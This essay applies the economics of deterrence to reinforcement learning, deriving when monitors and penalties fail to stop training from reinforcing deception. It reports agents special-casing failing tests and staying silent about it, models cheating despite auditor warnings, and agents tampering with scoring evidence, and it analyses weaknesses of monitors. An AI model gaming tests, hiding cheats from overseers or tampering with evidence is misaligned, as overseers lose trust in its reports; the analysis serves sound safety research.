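# Detection probability, detection delay and the incentive to deceive in long-horizon reinforcement learning

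## Reinforcement learning, deception and the theory of deterrence

Reinforcement learning is a training method in which a model attempts a task many times, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Developers of language models first used it to fit answers to human preferences, then to improve the models' mathematics and programming, and now to train agents that work through long tasks with little supervision.

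The score depends on what the scorer can see of an attempt, which is not always what happened. An undetected false claim of success gets the same score as a true one, and training then makes such claims more likely. Legislators have faced a similar problem for centuries. Offenders gain from their offences, only some offences are detected, and the authorities must decide how hard to look for them and how heavily and quickly to punish them. The theory of deterrence is the study of how those decisions change the amount of offending.

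### How a reward changes a model

A coding agent is a language model that can read files, edit them and run commands. In one task from the benchmark in *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026), the agent must update an interpreter for the programming language Lua to support Lua 5.4. Agents get two to four hours for each such request, and most of the tests are hidden from them.

The *policy* is the current model. It assigns a probability to each possible next action, such as a command or a message, given everything that has happened so far. In each *step*, the agent acts and sees the result. An *episode* is one complete attempt, from the first step to the final *reward*. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) is a survey of how training distributes credit over a model's actions, and it describes the reward for agents as typically a single number at the end. Here, the reward is 1 for success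 and 0 for failure.

Suppose that after fifty steps the interpreter still fails a few of the tests the agent can run. The agent can report this and receive a reward of 0. Or it can add a few lines that recognise the failing inputs and return the expected outputs, and then report that the upgrade is complete. If the overseer can judge the work only by those tests and the agent's report, the false report earns a reward of 1.

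What happens next is a *policy-gradient update*. For each episode the algorithm computes an *advantage*, A, which is the reward minus a baseline for what attempts at this task usually earn. It then shifts the model's parameters in the direction

A × ∇ log π(episode)

where π(episode) stands for the product of the probabilities that the policy gave to the actions taken, and ∇ log π is the direction in which that product's logarithm rises fastest. A positive advantage makes the episode's actions more probable and a negative one makes them less so. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the same A multiplies every action in the episode. Zhang points out how crude this becomes at length: one wrong tool call at turn 3 receives the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. The reverse holds too. Fifty steps of sound engineering and one false sentence at the end can share a single positive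 advantage, and nothing in the formula depends on whether the sentence was true.

GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, is a common way of setting the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it for mathematical reasoning. An older method, PPO, trains a second model to estimate the baseline; GRPO instead samples a group of attempts at the same task (64 per question in that paper) and compares them with one another. The advantage of attempt *i* is

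Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

and every token of the attempt receives it. A limit on the size of each update and a pull towards a reference model keep the policy from moving too far at once, but the comparison within the group decides which way it moves. An attempt that scores above the group's mean gets a positive advantage and one below the mean a negative advantage, as *OR Else* (2026), a paper on an alternative training objective, puts it.

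For example, in a group of eight attempts at the Lua job, two succeed, five fail and say so, and one fails but reports success. The table gives each attempt's advantage in three cases.

| Attempt | False report goes unnoticed (reward 1) | False report caught, reward forfeited (0) | False report caught and fined (−1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real success (2 attempts) | +1.29 | +1.73 | +1.46 |
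| Admitted failure (5 attempts) | −0.77 | −0.58 | −0.21 |
| False report (1 attempt) | +1.29 | −0.58 | −1.88 |

In the first case, the algorithm reinforces the false report as strongly as the real successes and makes the five honest admissions less likely. Forfeiting the reward leaves the false report with the same reward as an admitted failure, and only a fine lowers it further.

A rare deception that goes undetected is reinforced most strongly on hard tasks, because advantages are divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that this deviation is small when nearly all attempts at a question are right or nearly all are wrong, which makes the advantages larger. If seven of eight attempts end in admitted failure and the eighth is an undetected false report, that report gets an advantage of +2.65, about twice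 what it got in the easier group. If the monitor catches the report and only sets its reward to zero, all eight rewards are equal and the group provides no training signal for or against deception.

### Deception and incentive

The arithmetic above does not require the model to have a motive, although the words "deception" and "incentive" usually suggest one. *Deception* here means an output or action that leads the overseer to a false belief and so earns reward the overseer would otherwise withhold. A behaviour is *incentivised* when the training signal raises its probability, whether or not the model reasons about reward.

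A practical reason for leaving intent out is that a policy-gradient update reinforces a false report that earns reward, even if the report is an honest mistake. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) tested an agent on business tasks and found that it almost always reported success, whether its solution was optimal, mediocre or wrong. The agent treated code that ran without errors as a success and remained unaware of its shortcomings. Agents that failed in the benchmark by Zeng and colleagues often stopped early and reported success, having compared their work only with their own expectations. Some of these reports may be honest mistakes.

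The definition depends on what the overseer comes to believe, so we cannot tell from actions alone whether an episode was deceptive. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) reports a pilot with a small model in which some repositories contained tests that contradicted each other. A label based only on the record of actions marked nine runs as falsely "done". In all nine, the agent had edited the contradictory test and said so in its report, so the overseer was left with no false belief about the test.

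Ghosh then gave larger models programming problems whose visible tests no correct solution could pass, so that every pass was a cheat. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180, each time with a special case for the failing test. Across the three models in the experiments, all 55 cheats came with a plain admission when Ghosh asked for a final report. Unasked, Sonnet and its larger sibling Opus mentioned the special case in none of 52. They mostly wrote no visible text at all, and the episode ended as soon as the submission passed. Had this been training, with the reward fixed by the passing tests, silence would have been enough to collect it, and an admission made afterwards would have come too late to matter. (It was an evaluation, so no model learned anything from it.)

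*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) notes that a report can misdescribe what an agent observed, or what its files contain, even when the task succeeded. Such a fault is worth correcting, but it falls outside the definition if the overseer would have given the same reward for an accurate report.

### Long tasks and long records

The *horizon* of a task is the number of steps in an episode. In a long-horizon task, later steps build on many earlier ones, so a large set of separate problems does not qualify. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only given the previous attempts.

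METR uses "time horizon" in a slightly different sense. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in the working time of a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. It measures difficulty, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they finish. GPT-5, which METR added to its list in August 2025, had a time horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks gave unreliable measurements above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that the capabilities that matter for AI research are rising fast and becoming harder to measure. Their update adds tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable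 Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. On the original plot, the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months.

The growth trend in AI time horizons looks more reliable than any single horizon estimate. A pseudonymous reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that doubling times changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, while plausible errors in the human timings could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Some doublings are also harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) estimates that difficulty for AI barely rises between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks and climbs steadily after that.

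The episodes are already long when counted in steps. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) assembled a collection of runs in which those on two standard benchmarks for coding and command-line work average about 30 steps. The longest runs in the whole collection reach 200. One set-up that Zhang cites averaged 64 turns and 131,000 tokens, roughly the length of a book.

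Checking a single answer to a mathematics problem takes one comparison with the answer key. The Lua upgrade also produces an easily read result, a list of passed tests, but the value of that list depends on how the agent got the tests to pass. While hardening their benchmark against cheating, Zeng and colleagues found that a cache that returned stored outputs for repeated inputs made an encryption function appear 194 times faster, compared with 38 times for the reference solution. The outputs were correct and the timing was accurate, so a reviewer would have to examine the code or the record of the work to discover that the speed-up was not real.

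The decisive action may also come long before its effects appear, because an early error spreads through the steps that depend on it. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) tested several existing methods for finding the critical error in an agent's record, and they were right 35–50% of the time on short records and less than 15% of the time on long ones. The paper's own method did better, at just over 20% on the longest records. These tests covered mistakes rather than deception, which could be easier or harder to locate. Monitors also differ considerably. Of the seven that *The Oversight Gap* (2026) examined, two were nearly perfect on short sessions but barely better than chance on long ones.

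Closer checking is possible, but it takes time. For *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark whose runs reach a million tokens, a language model helped to analyse the full record of 1,300 attempts and gave each a suspicion score. At METR, software and people both flag suspicious runs, which several human reviewers then examine. The whole evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. Evaluators can wait that long, but a training run that waited two weeks for every reward would make almost no progress, and one that does not wait may update the model before anyone has found the problem. Newsroom America also notes that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is slow to confirm.

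### Certainty, severity and swiftness

Cesare Beccaria, a legal philosopher from Milan, set out the classical theory of deterrence in *On Crimes and Punishments* (1764). In this theory, the *certainty* of punishment is how likely it is to follow the offence. Beccaria thought that a moderate punishment people cannot expect to escape makes a stronger impression than a terrible one they hope to avoid.

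*Severity* is the size of the punishment. Beccaria argued that it needed only to exceed what the offender stood to gain, with an allowance for the chance of escape, and that anything more was useless cruelty. *Swiftness*, which criminologists also call celerity, is how soon the punishment comes after the crime. Beccaria's reason for favoring it was close to a theory of learning. He thought people associate a crime more firmly with its punishment when the interval between them is shorter.

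The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham put these observations in roughly quantitative terms in 1789. He wrote that a punishment must outweigh the profit of the offence, so it must be more severe when it is less certain or more delayed. In theory, then, severity, certainty and promptness can substitute for one another, and the economist Gary Becker later built a formal model of the trade-off between severity and certainty. Both classical authors wrote mainly about what people gain and lose by committing crimes, and less about what they gain and lose by obeying the law. The gains and losses from obeying matter a great deal for the coding agent, because it earns no reward for honestly admitting failure.

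To test whether the substitution works in practice, modern researchers measure the effects of certainty and severity separately, because when a reform both adds police and lengthens sentences, they cannot tell which change reduced crime. The US National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016) defines certainty as the likelihood of being caught and punished, and severity as the length of the sentence. Drawing on a review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, it concludes that the chance of being caught deters far more than the punishment does. It mentions swiftness only in passing.

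The certainty, severity and swiftness of punishment all have counterparts in training. Certainty becomes the *detection probability*, the chance that a monitor flags a deceptive episode in time to change its reward. Severity becomes the *penalty*, the reward lost on detection, including any added negative reward. Swiftness corresponds to a short *detection delay*, the time between the deceptive act and its discovery, counted in steps or training updates. The parallel is imperfect because legal threats work on people who foresee punishment, whereas policy-gradient updates work on rewards already received. Whether models also anticipate punishment is a separate question. Even if they do not, we can ask which detection probabilities, penalties and delays lead training to favour deception.

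## When undetected deception earns more than honesty

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an article that first appeared in 1968, treated crime as an ordinary choice. A person commits an offence if its expected *utility*, the economist's measure of how much someone values an outcome, exceeds what the same time and effort would bring elsewhere. On this view offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else, and only their costs and benefits differ. If an offence brings an income Y, the fine is F and the probability of conviction is p, its expected utility is

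p × U(Y − F) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

Raising p or F lowers this sum, so either change should reduce offending. Which reduces it more depends on the shape of U, which represents the offender's attitude to risk.

In 1972 the economists Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo applied the model to income tax. In their version, only the taxpayer knows the true income, and the taxpayer chooses how much of it to declare. The tax office carries out an audit with a fixed probability. If an audit happens, it reveals the true income, and the taxpayer pays a penalty on the undeclared part at a higher rate than the tax. Hiding some income pays if the audit probability times the penalty rate is less than the tax rate. The coding agent's position is closer to the taxpayer's than to a burglar's, because the offence is a false report and the authority can discover it only by a costly check.

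The expected loss from deception can be far smaller than the gain. In their survey *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, Polinsky and Shavell (2005) report that the US authorities audited 1.7% of individual tax returns in 1995, and that the usual civil penalty was 20% of the underpayment. A taxpayer who underpaid by a dollar could therefore expect to lose about two cents in repaid tax and penalty.

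### The break-even detection probability

Durlauf and Nagin (2009), in *The Deterrent Effect of Imprisonment*, reduce Becker's model to three outcomes: not offending, offending and escaping punishment, and offending and receiving it. Training has the same three. Let r_H be the average reward for an honest episode, r_U the reward for undetected deception and r_D the reward for detected deception. If the monitor detects deception with probability d, a deceptive episode earns on average

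(1 − d) r_U + d r_D

Deception pays when this exceeds r_H. Rearranging the inequality, and assuming that r_U is larger than r_D, deception pays whenever d is below

d* = (r_U − r_H) / (r_U − r_D)

The numerator is what successful deception gains over honesty, and the denominator is the penalty. If that gain is zero or negative, so is d*, and honesty does at least as well even without a monitor.

For each dollar of tax owed, an honest taxpayer loses $1, an undetected evader loses nothing and a detected evader loses $1.20. Evasion therefore has a lower expected loss than honesty unless the probability of detection is at least 1/1.20, or about 83%. That is nearly fifty times the probability of detection at the 1995 audit rate, even if every audit finds the underpayment.

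In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) applied Becker's model to language models in training and arrived at the same ratio. A *solver* answers a question, and an *auditor* decides whether to send the answer for closer examination. Behaving and misbehaving are equally good for the solver when the audit probability equals the extra utility of misbehaving divided by the gap between the rewards for a good and a bad verdict.

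Suppose that an honest episode earns 1 and an undetected deceptive one earns 2. Deception can earn more than honest success when the reward measures something open-ended such as speed, as with the cache that inflated timings in the benchmark by Zeng and colleagues. If detected deception earns −1, the gain is 1 and the penalty is 3, so d* is 1/3. If the developer only withholds the reward, so that r_D is 0, d* rises to 1/2. Reducing r_D to −4 lowers d* to 1/6.

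| Reward for detected deception | d* when honest work earns 1 | d* when honest work earns 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| −1 | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| −4 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

The last column is for a hard task, on which the model seldom succeeds and honest work earns only 0.1 on average. With r_D at −1, a monitor that catches half of all deceptions makes honesty earn more than deception on the easier task but not on the hard one. The same monitor and penalty can therefore train a model to be honest on some tasks and deceptive on others.

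Many tasks, like the Lua upgrade, give a reward of 1 for success and 0 for anything else, so a false report can earn no more than a real success. The average honest reward is then the model's success rate, s, and the formula becomes d* = (1 − s) / (1 − r_D). If the developer only withholds the reward, d* is the failure rate. For a model that honestly solves one task in ten, the monitor must catch nine deceptions in ten to remove the gain from deceiving, and on a task the model can never solve, it must catch every one. Hochberg (2026) reached much the same conclusion in *Fixed or just hidden?*, using a mathematical model of penalties in reinforcement learning. On unsolvable tasks where cheating takes little effort, withholding the reward stops the cheating only when detection is nearly certain. If the developer instead fines the model by setting r_D to −1, d* on an unsolvable task falls to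 1/2.

The relevant success rate is an average over tasks the model cannot tell apart. If a solvable task looks just like several unsolvable ones, the policy cannot learn to be honest on the first and deceptive on the others, so the unsolvable tasks lower the expected reward for honesty on all of them. Hochberg also subtracts a penalty for honest effort, which lowers that reward further wherever the training objective penalizes long or resource-intensive work.

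### False alarms

So far the monitor has never flagged an honest episode. Suppose it does so with probability f, and that the developer, who cannot tell the difference, gives a flagged honest episode the same reward r_D. Honest work now earns (1 − f) r_H + f r_D on average, and deception pays when

(1 − d) r_U + d r_D > (1 − f) r_H + f r_D

Solving for d gives a higher break-even point than before:

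d* = [r_U − r_H + f (r_H − r_D)] / (r_U − r_D)

If the monitor flags 10% of honest episodes, d* on the easier task rises from 0.33 to 0.40 when r_D is −1, and from 0.17 to 0.25 when r_D is −4. The heavier penalty still lowers d*, but false alarms raise d* more when the penalty is heavier.

To see when a fine helps at all, write r_D as −F. The average lead of deception over honesty is then

(1 − d) r_U − (1 − f) r_H − (d − f) F

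The fine appears only in the last term, so increasing it makes deception less attractive only if d exceeds f. If the two are equal, honest and deceptive episodes are fined equally often, and the size of the fine doesn't affect the incentive to deceive. If d is lower than f, a larger fine makes deception more attractive. For example, with a monitor that flags 10% of honest episodes and 5% of deceptive ones, raising the fine from 1 to 4 increases the lead of deception from 1.05 to 1.20. A larger fine lowers d* towards f, but never below it.

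A monitor could plausibly flag honest work more often than deception. An honest attempt at a difficult job may leave many failed tests and abandoned edits in the record, while a deceptive attempt leaves a tidy one. A model that learns to hide its deception can also lower d during training.

The law has an equivalent condition. Polinsky and Shavell allow for two kinds of mistake after the authorities have investigated someone: acquitting an offender, with probability ε_A, and convicting an innocent person, with probability ε_C. A person who doesn't mind risk then offends if the gain exceeds

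(1 − ε_A − ε_C) × p × fine

where p is now the probability of being investigated. In the notation used for training, p(1 − ε_A) is d and pε_C is f, so the expression is just (d − f) times the fine. Mistaken convictions weaken deterrence because they make obeying the law more expensive. The survey assumes that a court convicts the guilty more often than the innocent, which seems a fair assumption about courts. A developer would have to establish it for each monitor.

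That is difficult to do from the monitor's own output, because the number of flags does not show how many deceptions the monitor missed. Hochberg, who derives the same condition for fines in reinforcement learning, notes that the required fine depends on this unknown number. In one of the paper's examples, the fine must be more than 8.7 times the reward for success to remove the incentive to cheat on an unsolvable task, even with a monitor that never flags honest behaviour.

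### Rare, large fines

With no false alarms, the three break-even points for the easier task are a penalty of 2 at a detection probability of 1/2, a penalty of 3 at 1/3 and a penalty of 6 at 1/6. Each has an expected penalty of 1, which equals the gain from deception. A *risk-neutral* person, who cares only about averages, would treat them as the same. Becker predicted that equal expected fines deter risk-neutral offenders equally.

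Becker concludes that the cheapest policy is to catch very few offenders and fine them enormously. Catching people requires police and courts, whereas a fine only moves money from one person to another, so reducing the probability of conviction and raising the fine in proportion saves money without changing the number of offences. In Polinsky and Shavell's version, the fine is capped at the offender's entire wealth. If audits of training episodes always find the deception, auditing one episode in six with r_D at −4 deters deception as well as auditing every second episode with r_D at 0, with a third as many audits.

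Becker did not think this described real offenders. Early statistical work on American felonies suggested that offenders responded more to a percentage rise in the chance of conviction than to the same percentage rise in the punishment. In the model, that pattern implies that offenders like risk, and a small chance of a huge fine is a weak deterrent for people who like risk. Becker also noted that, in practice, judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very high.

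*Forfeiture of Illegal Gains* describes a proof that raising the probability of punishment can deter more than an equal percentage rise in the loss, even if offenders dislike risk. A preference for risk is therefore not the only possible explanation for the stronger effect of certainty. In training, the fine is only part of the penalty, because a detected model also forfeits its reward. With r_U at 2 and a fine of 1, the whole penalty is 3. Doubling the detection probability doubles the expected penalty, but doubling the fine raises the penalty only from 3 to 4. A developer who halves the checking and doubles the fine therefore reduces deterrence, because the whole penalty would have to double to make up for the reduced checking.

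*The Optimal Tradeoff Between the Probability and Magnitude of Fines* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1979) challenged Becker's case for rare, large fines by considering *risk-averse* people, who would rather lose $100 for certain than take a 1% chance of losing $10,000. Such fines deter risk-averse people more, as Becker had noted, but they also harm those who offend anyway. Some of these people gain more from the act than others lose, such as a person who takes food from a cabin in the wilderness. The risk of ruin makes them worse off and, unlike the fine itself, benefits nobody.

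Polinsky and Shavell's later survey explains this loss in terms of public revenue. When the fine rises, the authorities can cut the probability of detection more than proportionally and still deter the same number of people, so they collect less in fines and must raise taxes. If people are sufficiently risk averse, the lost revenue exceeds the savings on enforcement, and a smaller fine with more checking is better. Mistaken convictions strengthen the case for smaller fines, because the many people who obey the law then also risk being fined.

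### Which assumptions hold in training

Becker's offender has to look ahead and have some idea of how likely and how severe punishment is, though Becker did not require perfect knowledge or rapid calculation. Allingham and Sandmo's taxpayer does the same when filing a tax return, and Polinsky and Shavell's offender also suffers from uncertainty. The break-even formula can apply to a policy under training without any of this. Over many episodes, the average effect of the basic policy-gradient update on a behaviour depends on the average reward. In that sense the algorithm is risk neutral, even if the model is not. Hochberg likewise describes gradient training as moving behaviour in the direction that raises expected reward.

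Becker's equal-deterrence prediction therefore fits a gradient-trained policy better than it fits most people. The policy also has no wealth to exhaust, so a developer can set a fine of any size. The 1979 objection is weaker here because the basic reward calculation does not penalize risk.

However, the fit is good only on average, and the policy changes before there are enough episodes for the results to approach that average. With a detection probability of 1/100 and a penalty of 100, the expected penalty is again 1, but there is a 37% chance that a hundred deceptive episodes all go undetected. Until the first detection, every update that includes a successful deception reinforces it. With a detection probability of 1/3, the chance that even twenty deceptive episodes all go undetected is about 0.03%.

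GRPO also departs from the prediction because it divides each advantage by the spread of rewards in the group, and a large fine increases that spread. In the earlier example of eight attempts at the Lua upgrade, two succeed, five admit failure and one makes a false report. If the false report is undetected, it gets an advantage of +1.29. The table shows how detection changes that advantage at different fines, and how high the detection probability must be before the false report loses more than it gains on average.

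| Fine | Advantage of the detected report | Break-even d with GRPO's scaling | Break-even d from average rewards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −1.88 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| 4 | −2.54 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| 100 | −2.65 | 0.33 | 0.007 |

One attempt in a group of eight can never get an advantage below −2.65, however large its fine. In groups of this kind, a monitor that catches fewer than about a third of false reports therefore cannot compensate with larger fines, although the average rewards suggest that catching fewer than one in a hundred would be enough with a fine of 100. A fine that large also leaves almost no difference between real successes, which get an advantage of +0.40, and admitted failures, which get +0.37, so the group hardly teaches the model to prefer succeeding. An algorithm that subtracts the group's mean without dividing by the spread has neither problem, and the last column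 gives its break-even points.

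## Whether a trained model responds to threats or only to past rewards

The break-even formula applies even to a policy that has no information about the penalty. Most research on deterrence concerns people who know a penalty is possible, because a law deters only those who expect that they may be penalised for breaking it. How much of that research applies to a language model depends on how punishment comes to affect the model's behaviour.

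### Threats, experience and weight updates

In criminology, *general deterrence* means that the threat of punishment discourages people who have not experienced it, and *specific deterrence* means that a punishment discourages the person who received it from offending again. A driver may slow down after seeing a warning about speed cameras or after paying a fine, in both cases because they expect that speeding could lead to a fine.

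A language model could respond to a threat or a past sanction without any change to its weights. It chooses each action based on its *context*, the text it can currently read, which includes its instructions and the record of the episode so far. If the instructions mention an auditor, the model may act more cautiously, which would be general deterrence. If the context or a stored memory records an earlier sanction, the model may respond to that too, which would be specific deterrence.

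A weight update can change a model's behavior without the model expecting a penalty. The model normally doesn't see its score, and it starts each episode with no record of the last one. The update makes it less likely to repeat the penalized behavior. All copies of the model share the same weights, so penalizing one copy's deception changes how every copy behaves, and the distinction between general and specific deterrence disappears.

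A secret audit cannot deter people who don't know about it, but in training it works as well as a public one if it changes the rewards. An announced audit that never takes place may deter an agent that believes the announcement. However, the rewards stay the same, so the algorithm keeps reinforcing any deception that still occurs.

Weight updates can also teach a model to respond to threats. Suppose half of the training tasks mention an auditor, and the developer checks for deception only on those. The policy can tell the two kinds of task apart, so training may favour honesty when the prompt mentions an auditor and deception when it doesn't. The resulting model might react to similar words in a new prompt, whether or not an auditor existed. A test that only compares behaviour with and without a warning therefore cannot distinguish a model that anticipates punishment from one that repeats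 what past rewards taught it.

### How people estimate the risk of punishment

People seldom know the true risk of arrest, so deterrence depends on what they believe it to be. In 2011 Shamena Anwar and Thomas Loughran examined how these beliefs change, using repeated interviews with serious young offenders in Phoenix and Philadelphia. They modelled the offenders as Bayesian learners, who start with an estimate and adjust it towards their own experience. Offenders who committed a crime and were then arrested estimated the chance of getting caught to be 6.3% higher than they would have without the arrest. More experienced offenders changed their estimates less.

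A simplified example shows why experience has this effect. Suppose an offender estimates the risk of arrest at 30%, as firmly as if the estimate came from three arrests in ten offences. If the next offence leads to an arrest, the estimate rises to 4/11, or 36%. If it doesn't, the estimate falls to 3/11, or 27%, and after ten offences in a row without an arrest it falls to 15%. If the original estimate were as firm as thirty arrests in a hundred offences would make it, an arrest would raise it only to 31%.

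This research applies most directly to agents that remember earlier episodes or can see what happens to other agents. In ordinary training, a model keeps no record of how often deception is caught, and the algorithm can reinforce undetected deception without changing any estimate of the risk of detection.

In a 1983 article, the psychologist Terrie Moffitt treated the punishment of delinquents as a problem in learning, an approach closer to weight updates. Laboratory research in this tradition finds that punishment suppresses a behaviour best when it is prompt and consistent, and when the subject has another way to earn the reward. Consistency corresponds to the detection probability, and another way to earn the reward corresponds to a higher honest reward, r_H, which lowers d*. Both conditions therefore apply to training without any assumption about what the model expects.

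### Telling agents that a human will check

In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) tested whether a warning makes agents cheat less. They wrote 20 small Python tasks, each with a specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. In the palindrome task, for example, the program was supposed to ignore punctuation, but one test passed only if the program rejected "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". They told the agents to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but also said that the task would count as accepted when all tests passed. They counted an agent as cheating if it edited the test file or wrote code that passed the contradictory test.

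In half the episodes, the prompt included a warning that a human auditor would review every file change after the task. Each model attempted every task with and without this warning, at three levels of pressure, so each column of the table covers 60 episodes.

| Model | Cheated without the warning | Cheated with the warning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 75% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 43% |
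| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67% | 63% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 68% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% |

The main analysis covered five of these models and did not establish an effect. The warning multiplied the odds of cheating by 0.60, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.35 to 1.02, and the result was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The differences between models come from exploratory analyses, and Ozer and Nti added Kimi and Gemini only after the planned experiment. Still, Kimi's cheating episodes fell from 57 to 26, a drop too large to dismiss as noise, so some models do respond to a warning before receiving any punishment.

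It is less clear whether the warning would prevent deception. Kimi plainly explained the conflict to the user in 70 of its 83 cheating episodes, so the warning mostly reduced open rule-breaking. GPT-5.6 explained the conflict clearly in only 19 of 103, so its smaller response to the warning is more relevant to deception.

DeepSeek and Qwen cheated about as often after the warning, though they considered detection more. Among DeepSeek's cheating episodes, the share in which its reasoning considered detection rose from 18% to 53%, and among Qwen's it rose from 17% to 62%. In one episode, Qwen edited the faulty test after reasoning that a human auditor would understand why the fix was necessary. When Ozer and Nti separately gave the models hypothetical dilemmas, DeepSeek and Qwen often cited the risk of getting caught as their reason for refusing a shortcut. GPT-5.6 never gave that reason, yet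 it responded to the warning. A model's statements about punishment therefore don't reliably predict whether a threat will change its behaviour.

A sentence with no threat worked much better. Ozer and Nti told all seven models that the specification took priority, and that they should leave a contradictory test failing and report it. None cheated in 280 episodes, and they reported the conflict in 279. Much of the original cheating may have occurred because the models had not been told which rule mattered more. The warning about an auditor, which mentioned no penalty, could have worked partly in the same way, by leading the models to infer that the developer cared how they passed the tests.

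### Punished agents in a simulated town

*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) studied agents that actually received sanctions. In its simulated town, ten agents running the same Grok model could work, talk, vote and commit four crimes: punching, intimidation, theft and arson. Punching and intimidation raised an agent's Influence, a score that affected its pay. Other agents could report a crime, and a proven report led to an immediate sanction.

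Their third study compared two kinds of proof, with five runs of each. In one, proof depended on witnesses, and reports of real crimes succeeded at rates based on New South Wales police figures, ranging from 6.5% for arson to 48.6% for intimidation. In the other, a signed record of every action proved every report of a real crime. The prompts told the agents which system was in force.

One agent, called Anchor, committed 233 of the 272 crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour. Only eight sanctions were not followed by another crime by the same agent, and seven of those came just before the run ended.

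Anchor had reasons to continue, although this looks like a failure of specific deterrence. It had been instructed in its profile to create conflict, including through physical confrontations, and it reasoned that a report was more conflict. Intimidation was also profitable on average. Hyland-Wood and colleagues calculate that it earned 80 Influence and that the offender lost 210 if a report was proven, so the break-even probability of a sanction was 80/210, or 38%. Agents reported about a third of crimes, which put the actual probability at about 33% with the signed record and 16% with witnesses, both below break-even. An agent that weighed these numbers perfectly would therefore have kept offending. If Influence had been a training reward, weight updates would have made intimidation more likely despite the sanctions.

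By contrast, the other nine agents committed 28 crimes when proof depended on witnesses and 11 when it was certain. They had received only three sanctions in total, so their own punishments can explain little of the difference. An earlier study in the same town, in which agents could report crimes only at the police station, shows a similar pattern. The nine committed 39 crimes without enforcement, 18 when proof depended on witnesses and 9 when it was certain. Anchor's crimes rose from 152 without enforcement to about 250 under either kind of enforcement.

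General deterrence is a plausible explanation for the behaviour of the nine, though the numbers are small and vary widely between runs. Whenever proof was certain, a prompt announced it, so the announcement alone may have caused the behaviour. In any case, the threat seems to have worked on agents with little inclination to offend, whereas a developer would most need it to work on an agent like Anchor.

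### When threats lose their credibility

*Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety* (Graber, 2026) models anticipation mathematically. A *mean field game* describes a large population of similar agents, each responding to what the whole population is doing. Graber based the model on the July 2026 incident in which hundreds of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. Those agents had found an improper way to produce correct answers, and many believed that the scorer would check how they had produced them.

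In the model, attacking gives an agent a chance to alter the evidence. Let π be the agent's belief that the scorer checks, ψ the rate at which an attacker succeeds in altering the record, and η the rate at which it expects to be caught. Leaving aside the effects of other agents, an attack pays if

π × ψ > (1 − π) × η

The left side is the value of altering the evidence, which matters only if the scorer checks. The right side is the risk that tampering loses a score the agent would otherwise have kept because nobody checked. Rearranging the inequality shows that the agent attacks if π is above the threshold η / (ψ + η). With ψ at 1, the threshold is 0.2 when η is 0.25 and 0.8 when η is 4. Tampering is worthwhile only if the agent is sure enough that the scorer will check, and the more it expects to be caught tampering, the surer it must be.

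Telling agents that someone will catch them tampering therefore discourages tampering, but telling them that someone will check their answers encourages it if they can reach the evidence. Ozer and Nti's agents could not alter the logs, so that experiment could not have revealed the second effect.

Graber's model assumes that agents anticipate punishment, so it cannot show that they do. It also treats η as fixed. When discussing extensions to the model, Graber remarks that agents who watched others attack for days without consequence would expect less risk, and that deterrence would erode unless detection was "sometimes real and visible". This is a conjecture about AI agents, but it agrees with the Bayesian example, in which ten escapes halved the offender's estimate.

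A warning can lose its effect in this way only if agents have memory or can communicate, and the agents in the incident shared a message board. In training, an empty warning can lose its effect without either, because each time a model deceives successfully despite the warning, the algorithm makes deception more likely when that warning is present.

### The dispute over deterring AI

Nerantzi and Sartor (2024), in *‘Hard AI Crime’*, argue that the economic theory of crime suits some machines better than people. Their example is a trading agent that manipulates a market because this is the most profitable strategy, although nobody intended or could reasonably have foreseen it. No human is guilty of the crime, and blaming the agent makes little sense. However, an agent that chooses actions by their expected utility can factor in the loss from a sanction. Nerantzi and Sartor also argue that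 two objections to the theory, that people are often irrational and that the state should not use them as instruments of deterrence, do not apply to a machine that people designed to optimise and that has no moral rights.

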